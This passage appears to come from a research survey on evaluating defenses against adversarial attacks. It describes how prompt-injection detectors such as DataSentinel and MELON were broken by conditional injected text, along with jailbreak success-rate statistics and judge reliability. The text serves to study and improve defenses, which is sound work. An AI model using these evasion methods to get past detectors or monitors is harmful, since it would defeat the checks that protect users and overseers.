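| Compute | The attacker may do unlimited computation on their own machines. The evaluators report how much they used. |
| Claim | The attacker succeeds on at most 10 of 200 listed tasks. |

A critic who succeeds on 11 of the tasks has refuted the claim. Getting the assistant to write a misleading summary is a useful finding but does not break the defense, and neither does editing the assistant's own instructions.

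The line about queries matters because an attacker's success can depend on the number of tries allowed. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other language models over several rounds, adjusting to earlier responses. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was 0–1%. A paper that reported only that figure could fairly claim resistance only to attackers who get a single try.

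### DataSentinel and its secret key

In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) proposed a prompt injection detector that depends on a secret much like a cryptographic key. They instructed a separate language model, the detector, to repeat a random seven-character key and ignore the untrusted text that follows. If the key appears in the detector's output, the system treats the text as clean. Otherwise, the detector has presumably obeyed an instruction hidden in the text, so the system rejects the text.

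Earlier researchers had used this method, known-answer detection, with ordinary models. Liu and colleagues instead fine-tuned the detector to be easier to hijack, reasoning that a detector that readily follows injected instructions will reveal them. During training, they alternated between optimizing an attack against the detector and updating the detector to catch it.

Liu and colleagues state a good threat model. The attacker wants the application to carry out a task the attacker chooses, and can change the untrusted text in any way but can't change anything else. The attacker has white-box access to the application's model and to the detector, and knows the wording of the detector's instruction. Only the key is hidden, which Liu and colleagues justify by comparison with cryptography.

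The key also seems to pass the 2019 tests. The defender can easily replace it, and there are about 8 billion strings of seven capital letters, too many for an attacker to guess the right one. If the defender draws a new key for each text, learning an old one doesn't help the attacker.

But an attacker does not need to know the key. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called DataFlip, in which the attacker's text tells the model to repeat the key if an instruction to do so comes before the text, and to do the attacker's task otherwise. In the detector's prompt, that instruction and the key come just before the attacker's text, so the detector outputs the key and the text passes as clean. The application's model receives the same text without the detector's instruction, so it does the attacker's task.

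They first tested the principle on 500 random keys. To check that the detector was following the attacker's text and not its original instruction, they had the text ask for an extra word after the key. The detector produced both the key and the word in 94.8% of cases. In the full attack, DataSentinel caught between 1.3% and 12.7% of the contaminated texts for six of the seven injected tasks. It caught 53.5% for the seventh, summarization, which Liu and colleagues had used in training. The attack scored as high as 88.8%, counting only texts that passed the detector and got the application's model to do the injected task well.

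Choudhary and colleagues explain the result by splitting the probability that the detector misses an attack into two parts:

$$\Pr[\text{missed}] = \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$$

Here ε₁ is the probability that the detector ignores the attacker's text and repeats the key as originally instructed, and ε₂ is the probability that it follows the attacker's text, which also asks for the key. Fine-tuning the detector to follow injected instructions more readily lowers ε₁ and raises ε₂. Before fine-tuning, the detector missed at most 11.7% of DataFlip texts for any injected task, and afterward it missed up to 98.7%. However, the lower miss rate overstates how well the original model detected attacks, because it also rejected 79% to 100% of clean texts.

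Choudhary and colleagues stayed within the threat model that Liu and colleagues stated, and assumed a weaker attacker than it allows, with black-box access to both models. They also argued that hiding the wording of the detector's instruction would not help, because that instruction has a fixed answer and the user's request does not, so an attacker can write text that makes a model behave differently in the two cases.

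The break exposes a gap in the 2019 tests, which check whether an attacker can learn the secret. Here the attacker only needs text that puts the secret to use, which is possible because the secret is in the same prompt. Cryptographers have met a similar problem in chosen-ciphertext attacks, where an attacker without the key exploits a system that will use it on messages the attacker chooses. Choudhary and colleagues point out that early definitions of secure encryption overlooked this. For a language model defense, it seems sensible to also check whether the attacker's text can reach the secret.

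Liu and colleagues had come close to finding the flaw themselves. Their threat model and their idea for an attack were sound, but their versions of the attack were too weak. One of their adaptive attacks used a very similar handwritten condition, as Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge. Another used GCG with made-up keys in place of the real one, but ran for only 50 steps, a tenth of the number in the original GCG attack. Across these tests DataSentinel missed at most 6% of attacks, except when the application's task and the attacker's task were both sentiment analysis, where it missed 87%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the attacker no longer needing to inject an instruction, since changing a bad review's wording can be enough to get it classified as good.

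Nasr and colleagues broke DataSentinel in a different way. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write attacks, rewarding text that made both the attacker's desired answer and the secret key more likely. An attacker with the access Liu and colleagues grant could compute such a reward using a made-up key. The attack had to make the application do one of two tasks, sentiment analysis or spam detection, when the user had asked for the other. It got past the detector in every case, and the application then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. One successful text kept sentiment as a clue for deciding what was spam, so it seemed to redefine the user's task more than replace it.

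### MELON and its dummy prompt

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) protects agents, language models that can use tools such as email or a bank account, from instructions injected into the documents they retrieve. An injected instruction makes the agent act regardless of what its user asked, so MELON runs the agent twice. The second run keeps the same retrieved documents but replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt that asks the agent to summarize the content and carry out any instructions in it. If a tool call in the normal run closely resembles one from the second run, the user's request probably did not cause it, and MELON stops the agent.

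Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks with 629 attack cases. Four fixed attacks succeeded 0.24% of the time on average with GPT-4o and 1.27% with Llama-3.3-70B. Zhu and colleagues' threat model lets attackers alter documents, websites and emails but not see the agent's inputs or outputs. It does not specify whether attackers know that MELON is in use.

Nasr and colleagues class MELON with DataSentinel as a defense that relies on secret knowledge, in this case the neutral prompt. Zhu and colleagues printed that prompt in their paper, so it was not much of a secret, but it can be replaced. When they tried a paraphrase and three other tasks (sentiment analysis, grammar checking and translation), the success rate of their strongest attack on GPT-4o stayed between 0.95% and 1.43%.

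Hiding MELON's design from attackers would have achieved little. Nasr and colleagues ran an automated search that used a language model to propose attack texts and revise them based on the results. Without any information about the defense, the search succeeded in 76% of cases against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B. By chance, it had found texts that triggered the malicious tool call only when the user's real request was present. When given full information about MELON, the search quickly found a conditional strategy that included text instructing automated summarizers to disregard the malicious part, and success rose to 95%. Adapting the attack does not account for all of the gap between these figures and the original 1.27%, because a standard fixed attack already succeeded 23% of the time in their setup.

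A defender could switch to the grammar prompt, and a text that mentions summarizing might then fail. But most of the damage came from the search that used no information about the prompt.

Zhu and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee for a version of MELON that uses n different neutral prompts and averages the results:

$$\Pr[\text{missed}] \le \exp\!\big(-2n(\mu_V-\theta)^2\big)$$

Here θ is the similarity at which the system raises an alarm, and μ_V is the expected similarity between the agent's action and the actions in the extra runs when an attack is present. With 100 prompts, θ = 0.5 and μ_V = 0.7, the bound is about 3 missed attacks in 10,000. However, the bound holds only if μ_V is greater than θ, and μ_V depends on the attack. The guarantee therefore does not cover attackers who push μ_V below θ by writing text that stays inactive during the extra runs.

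MELON's threat model is also vague about the attacker's goal, which it describes as getting the agent to perform a malicious task. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that had evaded MELON. In about 73% of them, the attacker succeeded through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. MELON missed these attacks because it checks only tool calls. If MELON had claimed only to prevent unauthorized tool calls, they would not have counted against the defense.

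The same looseness makes it unclear what counts as a false alarm. MELON stopped GPT-4o on nine harmless tasks, and in all nine the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard these as real security risks, not errors. A user who wanted the list done might disagree. Specifying in the threat model which actions the user had authorized would settle the matter.

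### Limits on queries and computing power

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power, because they want to know whether a defense works, not how much effort it takes to break. They accept that some systems are secure only because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, but they distinguish such systems from a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours. The 2019 guidance likewise sets no limit on the attacker's effort.

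The argument for a cap is that real attackers face limits. A company can suspend an account that sends hundreds of suspicious requests, and someone who plants instructions on a web page may get few chances to see whether they work. A defense that forces attackers to use ten times the resources is useful even though a determined attacker will still succeed.

Results for MELON give some idea of how much more effort an attacker needs to defeat it. Nasr and colleagues allowed their search up to 800 queries per case and recorded how many it needed for its first success.

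| Model | Success without defense | Median queries | Success against MELON | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 100% | 13 | 89% | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 58 | 71% | 110 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 14 | 95% | 13 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B (a Llama model trained to resist prompt injection) | 96% | 37 | 84% | 77 |

The medians leave out cases where the search failed, so they somewhat understate the number of queries an attack needs. Even so, MELON at most roughly doubled the number of queries. It was more effective against human attackers. In a public competition on one pair of tasks, the share of successful submissions fell in five of six model settings, with the largest drop from 11.1% to 0.4%. Participants still produced 69 successful attacks against it.

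The table also shows how a low query cap can mislead. With a limit of 50 queries, the search would have lost at least half its successes against GPT-5 Mini, and the model would have looked much safer even though no defense had been added.

A cap on queries is reasonable if the deployed system enforces it and the evaluators use all of it. It should not simply reflect the evaluators' budget. The defender cannot, however, limit computation on the attacker's own machines, where the attacker can develop attacks against an open model or their own copy of a product. A cap on computation also would not have protected DataSentinel from DataFlip, which Choudhary and colleagues wrote by hand without any optimization.

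## Sanity checks, metrics and reporting

After choosing a threat model, evaluators still have to check whether their attack was any good. Carlini and colleagues list results that a correct attack should not produce. Any of these results is a reason to suspect the attack, even if the evaluator doesn't know how to design a better one.

### The 2019 diagnostics

Several of the checks rest on the observation that an attacker who gains options cannot do worse, because the old ones remain available. An attack that takes many gradient steps can do anything that the one-step fast gradient sign method can, so it should succeed at least as often. If it doesn't, the iterative attack is probably faulty. One common fault is a step size so large that the search keeps overshooting. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step for a single image. The loss should move in the attacker's favor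 at nearly every step.

The attack's success rate should also never fall as the perturbation budget grows, since every image within a small budget is also within a larger one. A drop suggests that the attack's search is flawed.

The same reasoning applies to access, as the case of thermometer encoding showed in 2018. White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, and when an attack without gradients does better, the usual explanation is gradient masking. The guidance recommends trying at least one attack that uses only the predicted label, because a defense has few ways to disrupt such an attack by accident. It also recommends checking whether the images that only the black-box attack could break have something in common. Random search is an easy extra test. A few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images should not turn up anything that the gradient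 attack missed. But randomized defenses can disrupt gradient-free attacks as well, in which case both kinds of attack fail and comparing them doesn't reveal the problem.

An attack with an unlimited budget should reach 100% success, because it can replace the image with a different one. Some robustness claims are impossible for the same reason. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 per pixel can turn any image solid gray, so no classifier can beat random guessing at that budget. On MNIST, the median Euclidean distance from a digit to the nearest digit with another label is less than 9, so a defense paper that reports a median distance above 9 to the nearest adversarial example must be wrong.

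If doubling the number of steps raises an attack's success rate, the attack had not converged. At a common perturbation budget of 8/255 per pixel, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues mention cases that needed a million gradient steps. They think few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so an evaluator has little excuse for stopping early.

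The remaining checks remove parts of the defense that may be obstructing the attack. Defenses often include changes that have nothing to do with security, such as an extra layer that compensates for a side effect. The evaluator removes the protective parts, keeps the rest and attacks again. If the model still looks robust, something that was never meant to protect it is breaking the attack. For a randomized defense, the evaluator draws the random numbers once and keeps them fixed, which should let the attack succeed. If it still fails, something other than randomness is stopping it, and the evaluator should fix the attack before gradually restoring the randomness.

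Failing any of these checks is good evidence of a bad attack, but a weak attack can still pass them. It can improve steadily as its budget grows, converge, and beat random noise while missing most of the adversarial examples.

### Per-example reporting

Evaluators usually run several attacks, and how they combine the results can change the conclusion. Suppose attack A breaks images 1 to 60 out of 100, and attack B breaks images 41 to 100. Each attack leaves the model with 40% accuracy, so the lowest figure in a table with one row per attack is 40%. But a real attacker can choose the attack separately for each image, and no image survives both, so the worst-case accuracy is 0%.

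Let c(a, x) be 1 if the model still labels image x correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. For a set A of attacks and a set X of images, the per-example figure is on the left:

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\min_{a\in A}c(a,x)\;\le\;\min_{a\in A}\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}c(a,x)$$

Ranking defenses by the right-hand side, the result of the best single attack, can put them in the wrong order. If A and B both break images 1 to 70 and nothing else on a second defense, its accuracy is 30% by either method. Judged by the best single attack, it looks worse than the first defense (30% against 40%), even though it is the only one of the two that protects any images.

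Carlini and colleagues note that the strongest attack often comes very close to the per-example figure. They still ask for the per-example figure, which takes no extra work once the attacks have run and prevents the unhelpful conclusion that one defense is better against attack X and another against attack Y.

### Planted adversarial examples

The 2019 checklist suggested trying a new attack on a model built to be vulnerable. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a test of the whole evaluation. The test modifies the defended model so that each image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, then runs the original attack to see whether it finds one.

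For an image x and budget ε, the evaluator samples random points well inside the allowed region and others exactly at distance ε. The evaluator then replaces the defended network's last layer with a new one, trained to put x and the inner points in one class and the boundary points in another. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every sampled boundary point is an adversarial example for x. If it doesn't, the evaluator skips that image. The other layers don't change, so whatever obstructed the attack on the original defense should still obstruct it here.

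The score is the share of images on which the attack finds an adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also run a random search that uses about as many samples as the attack uses queries. If random search does nearly as well as the attack, the test was too easy to be informative.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, and the original evaluations of eleven failed it. Earlier researchers had already broken nine of those eleven, but the other two had no known break. One of the two was a defense by Sarkar and colleagues, where the attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had left the network's batch normalization layers unfrozen, so the model's behavior changed during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack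 then found the planted examples every time and reduced the real defense's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues. Detectors need two tests, because a detector may reject almost nothing on the modified task, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also run an inverted test, in which the attack must find an input that the detector flags. The original attack on this detector targeted only the classifier, and it scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack that also imitated the internal features of an ordinary image scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

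Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed images away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected images the model had misclassified. The test missed this bug because the modified classifier always starts out correct. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test any harder. Conversely, four attacks that were strong enough to break their target defenses scored below 0.95, which suggests that stronger attacks exist.

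The evaluator has some influence over the outcome, because the recommended procedure starts with a very hard test and eases it until the attack scores nearly perfectly. The comparison with random search is the main safeguard against making the test too easy. The version in the paper also assumes a linear last layer. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it to two other designs and expect people who build unusual defenses to create their own tests.

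Zimmermann and colleagues also argue that critics of a defense should have less to prove. A critic normally has to produce adversarial examples, which can take weeks. They propose instead that if the defense's evaluation fails the test, readers should stop relying on the claimed robustness, even though the defense might turn out to be fine. Mathematicians similarly reject a proof once someone finds a bad step, without waiting for a proof that the theorem is false.

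### Indicators of attack failure

A low score on planted examples shows that an attack is weak but not why. To help diagnose the cause, Pintor and colleagues identified six ways a gradient attack can go wrong and provided an automatic indicator and a fix for each.

| What goes wrong | Sign that the software looks for | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | BPDA |
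| The gradient is too noisy to follow | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 points very close to the image | Average over many samples, as in EOT |
| The attack discards its own success | An earlier step fooled the model, but the final image does not | Return the best image found |
| The attack stops too early | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
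| The attack ignores part of the defense | The image fools a simplified stand-in but not the real system | Include the missing part in the attack |
| The search gets stuck | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss function |

Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) could discard successful attacks, a flaw that had gone unnoticed. PGD produces a sequence of images and may fool the model at step 40 but not at step 50. These implementations returned the last image whether or not it worked, so anyone who used them could have followed the 2019 guidance carefully and still overstated robustness.

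Pintor and colleagues re-examined seven defenses on 100 test images each. The defenses kept between 32% and 95% accuracy in their original evaluations, each of which triggered at least one indicator. After the fixes, none kept more than 9%. One ensemble of networks fell from 48% accuracy under a ten-step attack to 0% under a 100-step attack. No indicator fired for two models with sound evaluations, an undefended network and an adversarially trained one with 48% accuracy.

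Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defenses because earlier work had shown that their evaluations were wrong, which made the test easy. They also tried six newer models, most of them from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. On every model, at least one of two standard automated attacks failed on some images even with no limit on how much it could change them, and on one model both attacks failed on all ten images checked. Pintor and colleagues called these evaluations unreliable, but they didn't try to break the models, so their results don't show how far the published accuracies are from the true ones.

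The software can apply some fixes automatically, such as keeping the best image, but a person still has to decide how to bring an ignored component into the attack or which loss function to use instead. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which find known bugs but can't show that a program has none.

### AttackBench

The library bug raised the question of how good attack code is in general. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks against nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Each implementation could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per image, and the framework kept the best image found during the run.

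Their measure, optimality, builds on per-example reporting. For each image, they take the smallest successful change that any attack found. These minima define a hypothetical best attack, and each real attack gets a score from 0 to 1 for how closely it matches that best attack over the whole range of budgets. The score doesn't depend on a single ε, at which a poor attack may happen to look good. No implementation reached a perfect score, so combining attacks still helps.

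The same attack could score very differently depending on the library. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, reached 90.9% optimality on CIFAR-10 in its original code but about 26% in the ART library, for changes measured by their total size. By default, ART restarted the attack five times instead of once, which used up the allowed passes before the attack could search for smaller changes. The ART version still succeeded on 98.8% of images when the size of the change did not matter, so it would have nearly passed the 2019 check on unbounded attacks while greatly overstating robustness at realistic budgets. An implementation of another attack failed that check outright, with about 38% success.

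The original code is not always the safest choice either. On ImageNet with Euclidean distance, a library version of APGD scored 95.9% and the original scored 36.2%, apparently because their default loss functions differed. Cinà and colleagues have since added an online leaderboard, which helps evaluators pick a good implementation. But the benchmark runs attacks with their default settings on a fixed set of image classifiers, so a high rank is a reason to try an attack first but only weak evidence of how well it will work against a new defense.

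### Carrying the checks over to language models

Most of the 2019 checks have a counterpart for language models, although some are weaker in that setting. The table gives one way to translate them.

| Check for image classifiers | Counterpart for language models | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps beat one step | An attack that revises its text after each reply beats a single try | Revising doesn't help |
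| Success rises with ε, then levels off | Success rises with attempts or queries, then levels off | The curve is still climbing where the evaluators stopped |
| An unbounded attack always succeeds | The attack finds an input that the evaluators know to work | The attack misses it |
| White-box beats black-box | An attack with full access beats people and automated attackers without it | People win |
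| Adaptive attacks beat all others | The same | A fixed set of old attacks does better |
| Random noise does worse than the attack | Repeating the plain request does worse than the attack, given equal attempts | The two do equally well |
| The attack works without the defense | The same | Success is near zero on the bare model |
| The attack works with randomness fixed | The attack works when the model's random choice of words is fixed | The attack still fails |
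| Clean accuracy | Ordinary tasks completed, harmless requests refused | The evaluators report only attack success |

An unbounded attack has no natural equivalent when the threat model has no perturbation budget. The brute-forced test cases that Carlini, Nasr and colleagues used in 2023 are a substitute, and they work much like the examples planted by Zimmermann and colleagues.

### Success against number of attempts

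The number of attempts is the nearest thing to ε. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds, if the attempts are independent and each has probability p:

$$P(\text{success within }K)=1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 90 attempts succeeds about 60% of the time. Two papers could therefore report attack success rates of 1% and 60% for the same model, if one counts only the first attempt and the other counts the best of 90.

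Some developers now publish several points on this curve. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate of strong prompt injections against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Rates for rival models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, went as high as 92%.

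These figures also show why evaluators have to measure the curve instead of calculating it from the first point. At 4.7% per attempt, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured 63% is far lower, probably because the test cases differ in difficulty, with some broken quickly and others almost never. Still, success nearly doubled between ten and 100 attempts, so it would probably rise further with more. If evaluators count a case as broken once any attempt has worked, even a bad attack will pass the check that more budget never lowers success, because the curve can't go down.

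The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat's report on the system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its newer Mythos 5 had the best result to that date on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, but a best result is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were made.

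The number of attempts allowed also affects comparisons between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Vicuna: DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, and a method that keeps rewriting the request. With one response for DeepInception and up to 25 for rewriting, rewriting had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. With up to five responses for each, DeepInception led 66% to 16%. This change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, which may explain part of the reversal.

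An attack that gets many attempts at each request should be compared with a baseline that gets the same number. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without any jailbreak. With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100 responses per request, at an ordinary randomness setting, an automated judge counted at least one response as harmful for half of the requests. An informal manual check lowered that figure to about 42%. A jailbreak that reached 50% on this model after 100 tries might therefore be no more effective than sending each request 100 times without it.

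### Weak attacks on text

Evaluators of language model defenses still report results that the 2019 checks would flag. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make, on AgentDojo with a small open model and averaged three runs. Progent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, but an attack written to get around it succeeded less often than the fixed attacks did, at 2.6%.

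An attacker who knows about Progent can still use the old attacks, so the adaptive success rate is at least 4.2%, and per-example reporting might put it higher. The lower figure, 2.6%, mainly reflects the new attack rather than the strength of the defense. Narisetty and colleagues describe the result as one small data point from a single handwritten template, and they leave stronger, optimized attacks for later work.

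Checking the attack on the undefended model has become harder as models have improved. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audited six jailbreak defenses and found that four of the models refused every single-turn attack before any defense was added. On such a model, a success rate of zero with the defense in place is no evidence that the defense works. When the attacker split the request over several turns, however, every model gave way in a substantial number of conversations, with an average success rate of 42.1%. The single-turn attacks were too weak to show that a defense helped those four models. They could only show that a defense made a model more vulnerable, and each of the single-turn defenses did raise the success rate on at least one model.

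Comparing white-box and black-box attacks is the most troublesome check for language models, because gradient attacks often do worse than people writing prompts by hand. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues want human attackers in any thorough evaluation. Under the 2019 list, such a result suggests that the gradient attack is broken. This is partly right, since an attacker with the weights could have typed the same prompts, so the gradient attack is far from the best possible. But while the gap usually leads to a fault the evaluator can fix in image attacks, such as a masked gradient, an evaluator may run GCG perfectly on text and still lose, because its gradients and loss are only rough guides to what works. The failure of a gradient attack on text is therefore weak evidence for a defense.

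### Utility and over-refusal

The 2019 guidance recommends reporting the model's accuracy without an attack, because a defense that lowers it too much may not be worth having. How much loss is acceptable depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm a successful one would do. For defenses that reject inputs, the guidance also recommends reporting a curve of error rates at different thresholds.

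The problem is worse for language models because they can refuse any request, and a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Evaluators therefore need to measure how many ordinary tasks the defended model completes and how many harmless requests it refuses, under the same settings as the attack tests. Otherwise a developer could report security results from a strict setting and usefulness results from a lenient one.

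CaMeL defends an agent by tracking where each piece of its data came from and checking it before any tool call. Narisetty and colleagues quote it as completing 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, while using nearly three times as many tokens. That trade-off might be readily acceptable to a bank but not to the maker of a travel assistant.

### Who decides what counts as a success

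An image classifier's answer is right or wrong, so a flawed attack can only make a defense look too strong. When a judge scores a language model's outputs, it can make a defense look too strong by missing harmful outputs or too weak by flagging harmless ones.

Nguyen and colleagues scored eight jailbreaks in three ways. One method counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and another used a language model to judge whether the response was specific and convincing. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic was the best of the eight attacks under the first method, with a 96.0% success rate, but the worst under the second, with 2.7%. In 31 of 50 responses that the researchers read, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English.

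*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how little seven well-known jailbreak papers agree on what counts as a successful jailbreak. Some counted any response without a refusal, others required a direct answer, and others required a breach of OpenAI's or Meta's usage policy.

Judges also make mistakes by their own standards. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models were about as accurate when they flagged a response, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. Using the worst of them as the judge would make almost any defense look excellent, because it misses most harmful responses.

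False alarms add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 200, and its errors are independent, a model that never misbehaves will appear to fail on 39% of requests after 100 attempts each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in practice using 6,642 human labels. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that samples a model up to 10,000 times with small changes to the spelling, had the highest success rate before correcting for false alarms and the lowest afterward. On a balanced set of responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance. This probably understates their accuracy in general, because people labeled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, but those are the responses counted in published success rates.

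The simplest correction is to have people label a sample of the flagged responses and multiply the success rate by the share that are actually harmful. Gao recommends this, along with reporting how many harmful responses the judge misses. Better judges may also help. Huang and colleagues' system removes the parts of a response unrelated to the original request before judging it. It agreed with human labels in 97.27% of 330 difficult cases, though all the cases came from one model and were judged by the team's own definition of success. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of two Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, used a second, independent ruling on every apparent success. This removes false alarms but can't recover real jailbreaks that the first judge missed.

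## Fitting the attack to the defense: thirteen case studies from 2020

A failed sanity check shows that an attack is weak, but the evaluator still has to build a better one. The 2020 study of thirteen defenses mostly demonstrates how to do that. Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry wrote it, and all but Tramèr had also worked on the 2019 guidance.

Tramèr and colleagues considered only defenses from papers accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, because acceptance meant that independent reviewers had found the work interesting and sound. If two defenses relied on the same idea, or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, they kept only one. Twelve of the thirteen defenses protect image classifiers, and the other protects a speech recognizer. Five include a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. None relies on ordinary adversarial training alone, the approach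 that had held up in 2018, so the study does not provide evidence against it. All thirteen teams claimed robustness to white-box attackers.

For each defense, the four researchers first read the paper and looked for reasons the defense might fail despite its published tests. Then they read the code, which sometimes settled questions that the paper left open. For example, the Mixup Inference paper described one adaptive attack in the main text and a different one in the appendix, and the researchers had to read the code to find out which one the defense's designers had run.

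They used this reading to form hypotheses about the weak points. They then built a loss function on which gradient descent might succeed, chose a method to optimize it, and ran the attack. If the attack failed, they investigated why, changed the loss or the method, and tried again.

### Simplicity and six recurring themes

Tramèr and colleagues' most general advice is to keep the attack simple. They started with something close to ordinary gradient descent and added complexity only when that failed, because the cause of a failure is much easier to find in a simple attack.

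*Turning a Weakness into a Strength* proposes a detector that rejects an image if random noise changes the model's prediction too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the label. The paper tested the detector with an attack that minimized a sum of four loss terms, but gradient descent often struggles to balance even two. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an adversarial example that the classifier labelled with high confidence, then used binary search between it and the original image to find a point that passed both tests. Their attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples.

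They also identified six recurring themes. One is to attack the full defense, including any step that processes the image before classification. One defense used the Fourier transform to compress each image before classifying it. Its designers had attacked the classifier alone and then shown that compression undid the attack. But every step of the compression had a usable gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack on the compression and the classifier together. This attack fooled the defense by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

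An attack on a defense with many parts should concentrate on those that decide the outcome. One defense, a "generative classifier", used three networks, random sampling, a four-term score, and a detector. Three of the four terms hardly differed between classes, so Tramèr and colleagues attacked only the fourth and reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5%.

Changing the attacker's objective can also help. Aiming for each wrong label in turn is sometimes easier than aiming for any wrong label at all. The attacker can instead choose a real image from a different class and alter the attacked image until the network's internal representations of the two nearly match. This works well against detectors, because anything the detector computes from that representation will look normal.

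Evaluators should also try different ways of optimizing the loss, including methods that don't use gradients. Designers who combine a defense with adversarial training need to train with a strong attack, because the network learns to resist only the adversarial examples that the attack finds. Several of the combined defenses were less robust than adversarial training alone.

### Consistent loss functions

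The remaining theme is that the loss function should be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always corresponds to a stronger attack. Gradient masking makes a loss hard to maximize. An inconsistent loss has a deeper problem, because an attacker who finds its exact maximum may still fail. One way to write the requirement is that, for any two images x′ and x″ within the budget,

$$x' \text{ succeeds and } x'' \text{ fails} \;\Rightarrow\; L(x') > L(x'')$$

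The designers of a defense called Asymmetrical Adversarial Training used a loss that violates this. Their defense has one detector for each class, which gives the image a score h. The class with the highest score becomes the prediction, and the system rejects the image if even that score is too low. To attack it, the designers maximized the highest score among the wrong classes:

$$L(x', y) = \max_{i \neq y} h_i(x')$$

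In this made-up example, the correct label is "cat", the system rejects images whose top score is below 3, and the attacker can produce only two altered images.

| | Cat score | Dog score | Truck score | Designers' loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 9 | 8 | 0 | 8 | "Cat", so the attack fails |
| Image B | 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | "Dog", so the attack succeeds |

A perfect optimizer would choose image A, and the defense would appear to have worked. More steps, more restarts or better gradients would not help. If the attacker instead maximizes the dog score minus the highest other score, A gets −1 and B gets 1, so the optimizer chooses B.

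Tramèr and colleagues did this for each wrong class in turn. Once the target class had the highest score, they raised that score further so that the system would not reject the image. With the system set to reject 5% of clean images, its accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37%. In another version of the defense, an ordinary classifier chooses the label and only that label's detector has to accept the image. The designers' attack could waste its budget on detectors that did not affect the decision. Correcting this reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

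Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defense to survive. It was simple, its designers had built an attack specifically for it, and they seemed to have done everything right.

### k-Winners-Take-All

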